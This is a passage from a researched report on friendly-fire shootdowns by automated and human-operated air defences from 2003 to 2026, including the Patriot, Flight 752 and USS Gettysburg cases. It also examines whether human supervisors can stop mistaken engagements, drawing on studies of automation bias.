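Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had orders to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. The Defense Science Board notes that the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. A battery therefore had no reason to fire at a friendly jet unless its computer or crew mistook the jet for a missile, which happened in two cases.

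The first was a British Tornado, ZG710, which was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait with another Tornado in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from American witnesses.

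As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot software's description of an anti-radiation missile. The crew's screen showed the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

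The Patriot system misclassified the aircraft, and the crew fired the missile. The summary describes the crew launching it after the track had met all the criteria, and does not mention automatic launch. It lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, but in air defence an "autonomous" battery is one working without control from its headquarters, whatever its firing mode. This battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

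The board attributed the wrong classification to the Tornado's flight path, its silent IFF and the criteria in the Patriot's software. The crew's isolation mattered because they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. FlightGlobal instead attributed the wrong classification to the missing equipment, which it said restricted the Patriot to "autonomous mode".

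The criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement did not make up for this, because the computer's classification was enough to let the crew fire in self-defence.

IFF failed at both ends. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF, Mode 4, before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The navigator had checked that the switches were set correctly, but that check could not show whether the equipment was working. There was a procedure for aircraft with broken IFF, but the crew could use it only if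 they knew about the fault.

The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted code, Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used over Iraq, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board suspected that the poor link to headquarters had made the codes harder to get, and concluded that lacking them made the accident more likely. That finding may overstate the codes' value, because a power failure that disabled the Tornado's whole IFF set would have disabled Mode 1 as well.

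The board used its strongest wording for a Mode 4 reply, which it said "would have prevented" the classification and the engagement. It found that if the crew had waited, the computer would "probably" have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, and that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made a correct identification more likely. The crew did not wait because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's actual weapons or on spotting false alarms.

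The Tornado's route was also a factor. The crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but whoever wrote them had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way they faced. No machine was at fault in this part of the accident. A different approach path might have kept the Tornado from flying towards the battery.

US Central Command's investigators blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The American and British inquiries shared evidence and don't contradict each other on the main facts. But the American investigators mostly blamed a fault in the British aircraft, while the British investigators blamed a combination of the software, the rules, the training, the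 communications and the transponder. The British explanation is more convincing because aircraft equipment regularly breaks and a safe system has to cope with that. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin likewise told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Hansard, 2004).

The British findings took more than a year to appear. The *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* attributes 12 months of delay to a study of the Tornado's IFF and to difficulty getting American technical data in a usable format. The board's recommendations included further work on how the Tornado's IFF fails. The commander who reviewed its report added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

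### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

Soon after the Tornado was lost, the British commander Simon Dobb said the Americans had quickly revised the Patriot's rules of engagement. UPI (2003) quoted him assuring his crews "that there is no danger of inadvertent engagement". Two more accidents followed within eleven days of the Tornado's loss.

In the first of these, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. The newspaper dates this to 24 March. UPI's dates imply 25 March, but UPI also places the loss of the Tornado a day late.

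The Defense Science Board counts this F-16 attack on a Patriot battery among three fratricides and says the attackers believed the battery was an enemy missile system. The pilot chose to fire. A pilot warned that a missile radar is tracking the aircraft has only seconds to respond, and the warning doesn't prove who owns the radar. It isn't publicly known how the Patriot had classified the F-16 or whether the battery was about to launch. The newspaper describes the radar lock as preparation for firing, but that may be only an inference from what the radar did.

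FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* identifies the friendly aircraft that knocked out a Patriot radar as an F-16CJ, a version that specialises in attacking air-defence radars. Its usual weapon for this is an anti-radiation missile, the threat that the Patriot crews were supposed to watch for. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, by contrast, did no damage to coalition forces.

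### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Early reports disagreed on whether the fire was friendly or Iraqi. Some days later, Central Command acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot had probably hit the jet, according to CBS News.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two Patriot batteries mistook the F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The short published summary gave no reason for the misidentification and did not name the procedures, so the official record does not show whether the violation caused the death.

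Agreement between two batteries is weak confirmation because both run the same software and share its faults. Robert Riggs, a CBS reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, said that operators' screens had shown friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles, and missiles where there was nothing. In his account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, once ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. This is one journalist's testimony, but it fits the Defense Science Board's finding that the software and displays were poorly suited to the campaign.

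According to Scharre's fuller account, the launch began with a false ballistic-missile track. The crew did not yet have permission to fire, but received an order to bring the launchers from standby to "ready" as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired without a further command once the launchers were ready, and the interceptors homed in on White's aircraft. If this account is correct, nobody ordered the engagement, and the people involved apparently did not realise that readying the launchers removed the last obstacle to a launch.

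The official summary neither confirms nor rules out this account, but a later change in orders lends it some support. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, commanders barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic mode after White's death, and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. The ban on automatic mode would have mattered a great deal for White, but it would have done little to save the Tornado if, as the British board described, the Patriot crew decided to launch.

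For both cases, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of a largely automatic system, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing Mode 4 and providing safe return corridors for aircraft. The full report is classified, and according to the public summary, there is often too little data to establish the exact causes.

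### Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during the campaign's roughly 41,000 coalition sorties, or one for every 20,500. At that rate, a pilot who flew 30 sorties would have had about a 1 in 680 chance of being shot down by a friendly Patriot.

Two events are too few to establish a reliable rate. If such accidents happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. The risk also varied between sorties. It was much higher for an aircraft descending towards a base behind a Patriot radar than for one landing on a carrier without passing a battery, which faced almost no risk.

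The result looks worse as a share of the Patriots' known targets. They engaged nine hostile ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 known targets, or 18%, were friendly. There may have been other targets, since one briefing to the Defense Science Board covered "volleys 2-15", though several volleys can go to one target. These losses also stood out among the coalition's losses because Iraq's air force posed almost no threat. The Tornado was the only aircraft the Royal Air Force lost in the war.

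These figures don't show that using Patriot was a mistake. The nine missiles might have killed many more than three people, especially if they had hit a crowded camp or carried chemical warheads, as commanders feared at the time. But the number of lives saved is unknown, and there were alternatives to switching off a battery. The British board preferred changes, such as narrower criteria for one type of missile, that would not necessarily have weakened the defence against ballistic missiles.

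### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured more than a dozen during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha, in the Northern Cape. A radar and a computer can aim guns of this type, but the guns were reportedly firing at ground targets at the time, which does not require the radar.

Many accounts present the accident as a robot running amok. This version began with an army spokesman, who said within days that the computerised gun seemed to have jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably. Before the inquiry had reported, Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South African air-defence guns, told reporters he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun swing out of control several times in trials a decade earlier, in the 1990s.

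The military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. Presenting its findings in early 2008, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, said a small pin had sheared in the mechanism that switches the gun between hand and motor-driven aiming. The barrels swung round while the gun was firing and sent a short burst along the line of neighbouring guns, where the soldiers were.

It is still disputed whether the software or electronics contributed, and outsiders cannot check because the public has mainly the minister's account. Responsibility is also unsettled, because a pin can shear through bad design, poor maintenance or rough handling. Whatever made the gun turn, a physical stop that kept the barrels within a safe arc, or a different layout of the firing line, might have saved the soldiers.

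No public evidence suggests that the gun detected the soldiers or selected them as targets. Even if a software error had driven the motor, the fault would have been in aiming and would tell us little about how machines identify targets. The case is good evidence that powered weapons need mechanical limits, but most retellings use it as evidence about autonomous targeting, which it supports poorly.

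### Who or what started the fire

The cases fall into three groups. In the first, the machine selected and fired on a target that no person had chosen. In the second, people decided to fire after a machine indicated a threat. The third contains only the South African accident, whose most likely cause was a broken part.

The F/A-18 case belongs with the machine-started cases only if Scharre's account of the launch is right. The Yūgiri's placement is also doubtful, because a person reportedly gave the order to fire but the gun picked the aircraft. The Vincennes fits its group imperfectly, because the crew acted on one stray IFF reply and overlooked correct data from their own ship.

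By this classification, people ordered the fire that caused 292 of the 302 deaths. Nearly all of those deaths were on one airliner, so the total is weak evidence of which kind of accident is more common.

| Origin of the fire | Case | What the machine did | What people did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Locked on to chaff and fired | Raised a false alarm, launched chaff, set automatic mode | 0 |
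| Machine, after an order to fire | Yūgiri, 1996 | Locked on to the towing aircraft | Reportedly ordered fire too early | 0 |
| Machine, probably | F/A-18, 2003 | Showed a false missile and reportedly launched by itself | Left automatic mode on, made launchers ready | 1 |
| People, on machine advice | Vincennes, 1988 | Recorded correct data, but also displayed a stray IFF reply | Misread and misreported the data, fired | 290 |
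| People, on machine advice | Tornado, 2003 | Classified the jet as a missile | Accepted the classification, fired | 2 |
| People, on machine advice | F-16 and Patriot radar, 2003 | Patriot radar locked on to the jet | Pilot took the radar for an enemy's and fired | 0 |
| Mechanical failure, according to the inquiry | South African gun, 2007 | Swung out of its safe arc while firing | Placed guns and soldiers in a line without an effective stop | 9 |

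## What do the incidents since 2020 add?

In the two best-documented mistaken shootdowns since 2020, a person again decided to fire after equipment gave misleading information. An Iranian missile crew destroyed an airliner near Tehran, and an American cruiser hit a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. Much less is public about the other recent cases. In one, over Kuwait, suspicion shifted within days from a ground battery to a fighter pilot.

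### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at a Ukraine International Airlines Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had launched missiles at bases in Iraq a few hours earlier, and its air defence crews expected the United States to retaliate.

The unit had a Tor M-1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. According to World of Aviation's summary, Iran's civil aviation authority said in 2020 that the launcher was misaligned, so its crew read the airliner's heading as 056 degrees, roughly north-east, when it was flying north-west on 309 degrees. The authority said that communication with the coordination centre then failed and the operator fired without receiving a reply.

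A misaligned launcher can still hit its target because its missiles steer by the same radar, but the error matters when somebody compares the screen with a map. If the radar is off by 105 degrees, an aircraft 10 km away appears almost 16 km from its true position. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, set up its own inquiry. The Forensic Team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* concluded that an error of this size would probably have made the airliner seem to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq, rather than from the airport to the south-east. But a wrong bearing doesn't change the displayed height or speed. A Guard commander said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile, but a cruise missile would not normally climb steadily away from an airport.

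The same commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide. That may excuse the first missile but is a poor excuse for the second, because the Forensic Team found that the operator fired it after seeing that the first had not destroyed the aircraft. Missile experts told the team that he could probably have stopped a missile in flight by ending the radar guidance. Iran itself said he had no authority to fire either missile without permission.

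The Tor showed a false direction because people had set it up badly, and a human operator classed the airliner as hostile and fired twice. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator made a mistake, but it rejected Iran's attempt to explain the disaster mainly by his actions. The team thought somebody should have noticed the 105-degree error, and Iran never explained why the rest of the crew and the next level of command did not.

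Earlier decisions also put the airliner at risk. Iranian officials had rated the chance of misidentifying a civilian aircraft as "low" and kept the airspace over Tehran open. The Forensic Team calls the analysis behind that rating severely flawed. Under the raised alert the military had to approve departures, and it approved Flight 752 at 6:10, about five minutes before the first missile reached it. Either the approval never reached the launcher's crew, or the crew could not match it to a track that seemed to come from Iraq. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) lists three questions the board had asked Iran: what led to the launch, why the airspace stayed open, and why airlines kept flying in it. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and the Forensic Team judged that it fell well short of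 giving a credible explanation.

### Friendly missiles over the Red Sea

From late 2023 the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, attacked ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones, and Western navies sent warships to stop them. On 26 February 2024 the German frigate Hessen fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at a large drone it couldn't identify. Germany's defence ministry said the crew had first asked allies in the area, and none had claimed the drone. It was an American MQ-9 Reaper, reportedly on a separate American mission with its transponder off. The Reaper survived only because both missiles fell into the sea, reportedly due to a technical defect. The crew decided to fire, but it isn't public what the ship's computer had recommended.

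Much more is known about the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, which directed air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, it fired SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were coming in to land on the carrier. One hit a jet moments after both crew members had ejected, and the other narrowly missed. The carrier's aircraft had just struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. The crew mistook the jets for more anti-ship missiles.

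The Navy published its investigation a year later, heavily redacted. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the IFF faults that sailors had seen on the ship. Replies on the screen were out of date, replies in the newer Mode 5 did not appear, and the system failed to match replies to the tracks that ships share. Link 16, the data network on which friendly aircraft report their positions, had also been failing. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports an outage of about three hours that evening. Until shortly before the launches, the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble.

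The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had come on while the jets were returning. The jets appeared as "unknown", and people on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Because of these two ordinary failures to pass on information, the crew thought the tracks could not be friendly.

Investigators put most of the blame on the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake but did not challenge it firmly, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also thought that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. His staff had heard a pilot call "Stop shooting at us" over the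 radio, but for almost five minutes the officer running the watch gave no order to hold fire.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This makes the Gettysburg a better example of automation bias than the Vincennes, whose crew overlooked correct data from its own computer. Even so, sailors who have not been told about a fault have little reason to distrust their screens. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* finds the shootdown more puzzling because the Gettysburg had far better sensors and networks than the Vincennes had in 1988. It is less puzzling if the crew did not know which of these systems were working.

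Both the equipment and the crew contributed to the shootdown. A Navy officer said the IFF software problem was "across the board" and not confined to cruisers, which makes it a real case of one fault repeated across many copies of a system. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. But more than 30 of its surface warships had been in sustained combat, and the Gettysburg is the only one publicly known to have shot down a friendly crewed aircraft, so the software fault alone was probably not enough to cause the mistake. The cruiser had also spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its strike group and had missed the planning for that night's raid. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to poor joint training, too little challenge to decisions and lack of cohesion, but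 leaves out the equipment's role and does not mention IFF or Link 16.

Accounts differ on what happened to the second missile. The two crew members of the Super Hornet it was fired at saw its motor burn out and estimated that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them (perhaps 18 to 37 metres). AP reports that the ship stopped the missile just before impact. If so, somebody aboard the ship recognised the error in time to save the crew. If the missile fell short, they survived through luck and the pilot's decision to accelerate. The public version of the investigation does not establish which account is correct.

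### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The defenders' error was a miss, a failure to stop a hostile drone.

A day later, officials said the troops might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one that was returning to the base at the same time. This early account, reported in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan*, is still widely repeated. The Army's later investigation, as Stars and Stripes (2025) describes it, supports a different explanation. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team was following the American drone. About a minute later the screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the team's attention and the base's surveillance camera stayed on the American drone as it came in to land. By 5:35 the attacking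 drone was close enough to hear.

The machine had detected the drone and displayed it as unknown. By this account nobody examined the track, which is a different failure from examining it and judging it friendly. The team had about four minutes, a long time in missile defence, and had known for more than an hour about talk of a drone attack on a militia-linked Telegram channel. A quicker response might still have failed. Ammon News' *Report reveals failures behind attack on U.S. base in Jordan*, which reprints a Washington Post investigation, says the base's only counter-drone defences were electronic, so it had no gun or missile to fire at the drone.

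The Tower 22 attack is the best recent argument for automatic defence, because a machine would have tracked the attacking drone and the American one at the same time. But a gun that fired at every unidentified object approaching the base would also have needed a reliable way to avoid hitting the American drone, which was landing then, and the Red Sea cases show how easily such safeguards can fail.

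### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait within a short time. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to mistaken fire from "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many people took this to mean that a missile battery had shot the fighters down, and the loss of three aircraft together looked like a machine repeating one error.

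Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) recounts that sources told The Wall Street Journal a single pilot had fired three missiles. According to Air Data News, one jet's missing tail fins and burning rear fuselage were consistent with a missile that came from behind, which gives this version some support.

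Neither government has publicly confirmed it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), in a version that covers events up to September, records only that CENTCOM reported three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait, so the official record does not establish which weapon hit them. The crewed fighter is the more likely explanation. If it is correct, a person chose each target and launched each missile, so the case is not evidence about autonomous fire.

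The incident can still show how identification fails when defenders expect an attack. An Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and the defenders were reportedly on edge. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* reports that investigators were checking whether the electronic identification worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the American routes, whether the two sides could talk to each other, and whether jamming had interfered. All four factors also affect a ground battery's ability to identify aircraft.

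The case also weakens one argument for human control, that people vary too much to repeat an error as a machine would. If the reports are right, one man shot down three aircraft because of the same false belief. The Tor operator fired twice at the same airliner, and the Gettysburg engaged two jets in about a minute. A software fault can affect a whole army, unlike one pilot's mistake, but a person may well repeat a wrong identification until something contradicts it.

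### Shooting at one's own drones

Counter-drone weapons have brought a new kind of mistake, in which nobody is aboard the target. In February 2026 the US government suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, and reopened it within hours. Officials cited drones from Mexican drug cartels. Press reports said that border officers had used a laser weapon lent by the military without first agreeing its use with the aviation regulator, and that one of its targets was a party balloon. Later that month, members of Congress said the military had used a laser near Fort Hancock, Texas, to shoot down one of the border agency's own drones. The agencies acknowledged engaging a drone that had seemed threatening. No published evidence suggests that the laser chose its own targets in either case. The Fort Hancock mistake resembles the Hessen's because in both cases one part of a government or alliance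 did not know what another part was flying.

Soldiers in Ukraine have often described losing drones to their own side's jammers and guns, because a unit in a trench can't tell whose drone is overhead. There is no reliable public count of these losses. Some of them happen without anyone selecting a target, because a jammer disables friendly and hostile drones alike.

Some of these losses may be acceptable. Suppose that destroying a friendly drone is a twentieth as bad as letting an attacker through. By the comparison used earlier to set the engagement threshold, a unit should then fire at anything with more than about a 5% chance of being hostile. A unit that follows this rule will destroy many of its own drones and still be better off overall. The rule becomes dangerous when crews apply it to an object they have only assumed to be a drone. At 5%, they would fire at aircraft that were nearly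 always harmless, some of them with people aboard.

### What mass drone attack has changed

Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 very rarely faced attacks. By December 2024, the Houthis had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in little over a year. Hostile tracks are now more common, so an alarm is more likely to be correct on average. But alarms are less reliable than that average when friendly aircraft are returning through the same airspace. The Gettysburg's crew had spent hours shooting at real missiles and drones when the Super Hornets approached.

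Drones also draw friendly aircraft into the area where ships and batteries are firing. On the night of the shootdown, commanders reassigned strike jets to hunt incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The crew of the jet that was shot down saw the SM-2 rise and at first assumed it was meant for a drone they were also looking for. Plans to keep friendly aircraft out of a defended zone are harder to follow when those aircraft are part of the defence.

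Long campaigns also wear down equipment and attention. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks, and the strike group had done little about it. A vice admiral who reviewed the investigation wrote that he had failed to judge the total risk that had built up in the group. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado loss found similar faults in identification, communications and training. The recent cases also show that such faults can persist in a force with modern equipment and months of warning.

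Air defences used against drones can also endanger airliners. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines jet was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were responding to Ukrainian drones. Missile fragments damaged the jet, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. President Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. It is still unclear whether a crew mistook the airliner for a drone or aimed at a drone near it, and which firing mode was in use.

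### What governments disclose

The first official accounts of these events have been unreliable. CKOM reported that Iran denied shooting down Flight 752 until Western nations presented evidence. After the Gettysburg shootdown, Central Command's first statement mentioned only one aircraft. Fox News learned of the second from a source two days later. The public did not learn that the cruiser had also targeted a third, without firing at it, until the Navy released its investigation. In December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz. The Yeshiva World's *FRIENDLY FIRE* (2026) relays a still unconfirmed report that another US fighter shot it down.

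| Case | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 752, 2020 | Iran denied a shootdown | Iran admitted it after three days and blamed the operator |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Drone perhaps mistaken for an American one | Track displayed as unknown, while the team watched another drone |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | One friendly jet engaged | Two engaged, a third targeted |
| Azerbaijan Airlines jet, 2024 | Russian officials suggested a bird strike | Putin said Russian missiles had exploded beside it |
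| F-15Es, 2026 | "Kuwaiti air defenses" | Probably a crewed fighter, not officially confirmed |
| F-16, December 2026 | Iranian missile | Reportedly another American fighter |

Several of these corrections depended on evidence that was hard to hide, such as an airliner's wreckage, ejected pilots or angry aircrew. A missed shot at a friendly drone seldom leaves such evidence. The Hessen's error became public partly because journalists and members of parliament asked about it. Even when an inquiry is finished, the public may learn little from it. The Army withheld more than half of its report on Tower 22, which is more than 4,500 pages long.

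Lists of losses don't fill the gap. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) called the May edition of the Congressional Research Service's list the most complete public account of the air war against Iran, although its compilers couldn't see classified damage assessments. The Aviationist's *Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026) found notable omissions in the list. The later edition lists 81 aircraft, partly because the losses had continued. A list of lost and damaged aircraft also leaves out every near miss. Counting only lost or damaged aircraft gives one mistake for the Gettysburg that night, counting engagements gives two, and counting aircraft wrongly targeted gives three.

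The share of near misses that become public is unknown, so the actual number could be twice the number of known cases or twenty times it. Calculating a rate would also require the number of friendly and civilian tracks that passed safely through the same defences, which no armed force in these cases has published.

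## Can a human supervisor stop a mistaken engagement?

To stop a mistaken engagement, a supervisor must notice the error, have information that the machine lacks, have enough time to act, and have the authority and means to override the machine. If any of these is missing, the engagement goes ahead. If each condition is met 80% of the time when the earlier ones are met, the supervisor would stop only 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

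### Many tracks and a few seconds

An error is hard to notice among many tracks because a wrong label usually looks the same as a right one. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot choosing from a list of targets that a drone's software has rapidly produced. In the rush, the pilot might not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft. Software can also leave out options, and even a careful commander can't question an option that isn't shown. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts a commander who gives too much weight to a machine's recommendation with one who never sees the alternatives.

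A supervisor who sees only the machine's conclusion has little basis for checking it. Suppose the software and the supervisor, each working alone, would mistake 10% of friendly jets for missiles. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about only 1% of the jets, but if the supervisor relies on the software's label, that figure rises to nearly 10%. The isolated Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had little more than the software's label to rely on. A flight schedule, a camera image or a radio call to a neighbouring unit can give a supervisor a separate reason to doubt the label.

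Using that information takes time, and a supervisor with a dozen tracks and only a few seconds for each cannot make a radio call. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that automation bias is strongest in the same conditions that make autonomous fire necessary.

People may not stop a mistaken engagement even when they have the time and authority to do so. In 2024, the order for the USS Gettysburg's crew to hold fire came only after a long delay. In other cases, people have no way to intervene. A tank crew using Trophy, for example, cannot veto an individual shot.

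### Patriot's crews

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles briefly in service in the 1970s. John Hawley, the Army psychologist, explains in his report for CNAS that Safeguard ran almost by itself once somebody authorised it to start. That was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates lower down, where tracks are much easier to misidentify. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested the software was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

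The Army became very confident in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in that war. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the known problems of automation in air defence, but his warnings had no effect. After the two shootdowns of 2003, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

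In 2004 an Army general asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people can't stay highly alert for long when nothing unusual happens. A system that is right day after day makes this worse, because operators stop checking it. They also lose skill because the machine does the work they used to practise on. When something odd appears, they are slower to detect it and must work out what is happening before they can intervene.

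Hawley argues that automation often increases the training that supervisors need. He calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". A supervisor must understand how the software classifies tracks and when it is likely to be wrong, and must learn this without the daily practice of running engagements by hand. Hawley wants crews to train on difficult cases and criticises Army courses that relied on rote drills. Simulators are of limited help because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in.

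The loss of the Navy F/A-18 in 2003 illustrates how little an extra safeguard helps if people don't know what the system will do next. Hawley gives the same account of the launch as Scharre, but adds that commanders had put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado to get a "second look" before any engagement. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not ending the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had engaged.

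After 2003 the Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script.

Hawley's evidence is strong on what kinds of mistake to expect, because he had described them in writing 11 years before the accidents. It is weaker on how much training would help, because he does not compare error rates between crews with more and less training. He also calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects. Training can teach people when to doubt the machine, but it may do little for their attention during a long quiet watch. Hawley thinks automatic fire is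 clearly necessary against a mass missile attack, when a crew that trusts the machine too little may be unable to cope.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

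In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested for both with an aircraft-identification task. About 9,000 adults took part, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

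Each person learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by a few visible features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers said the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. About half of the recommendations, chosen at random, were wrong.

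Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they already knew about AI:

| Measure of AI background | Chance of changing answer at the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
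| Experience (programming, use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know nothing about AI are slightly averse to it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot are better balanced. Respondents also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested, and less often when they themselves had done well during practice.

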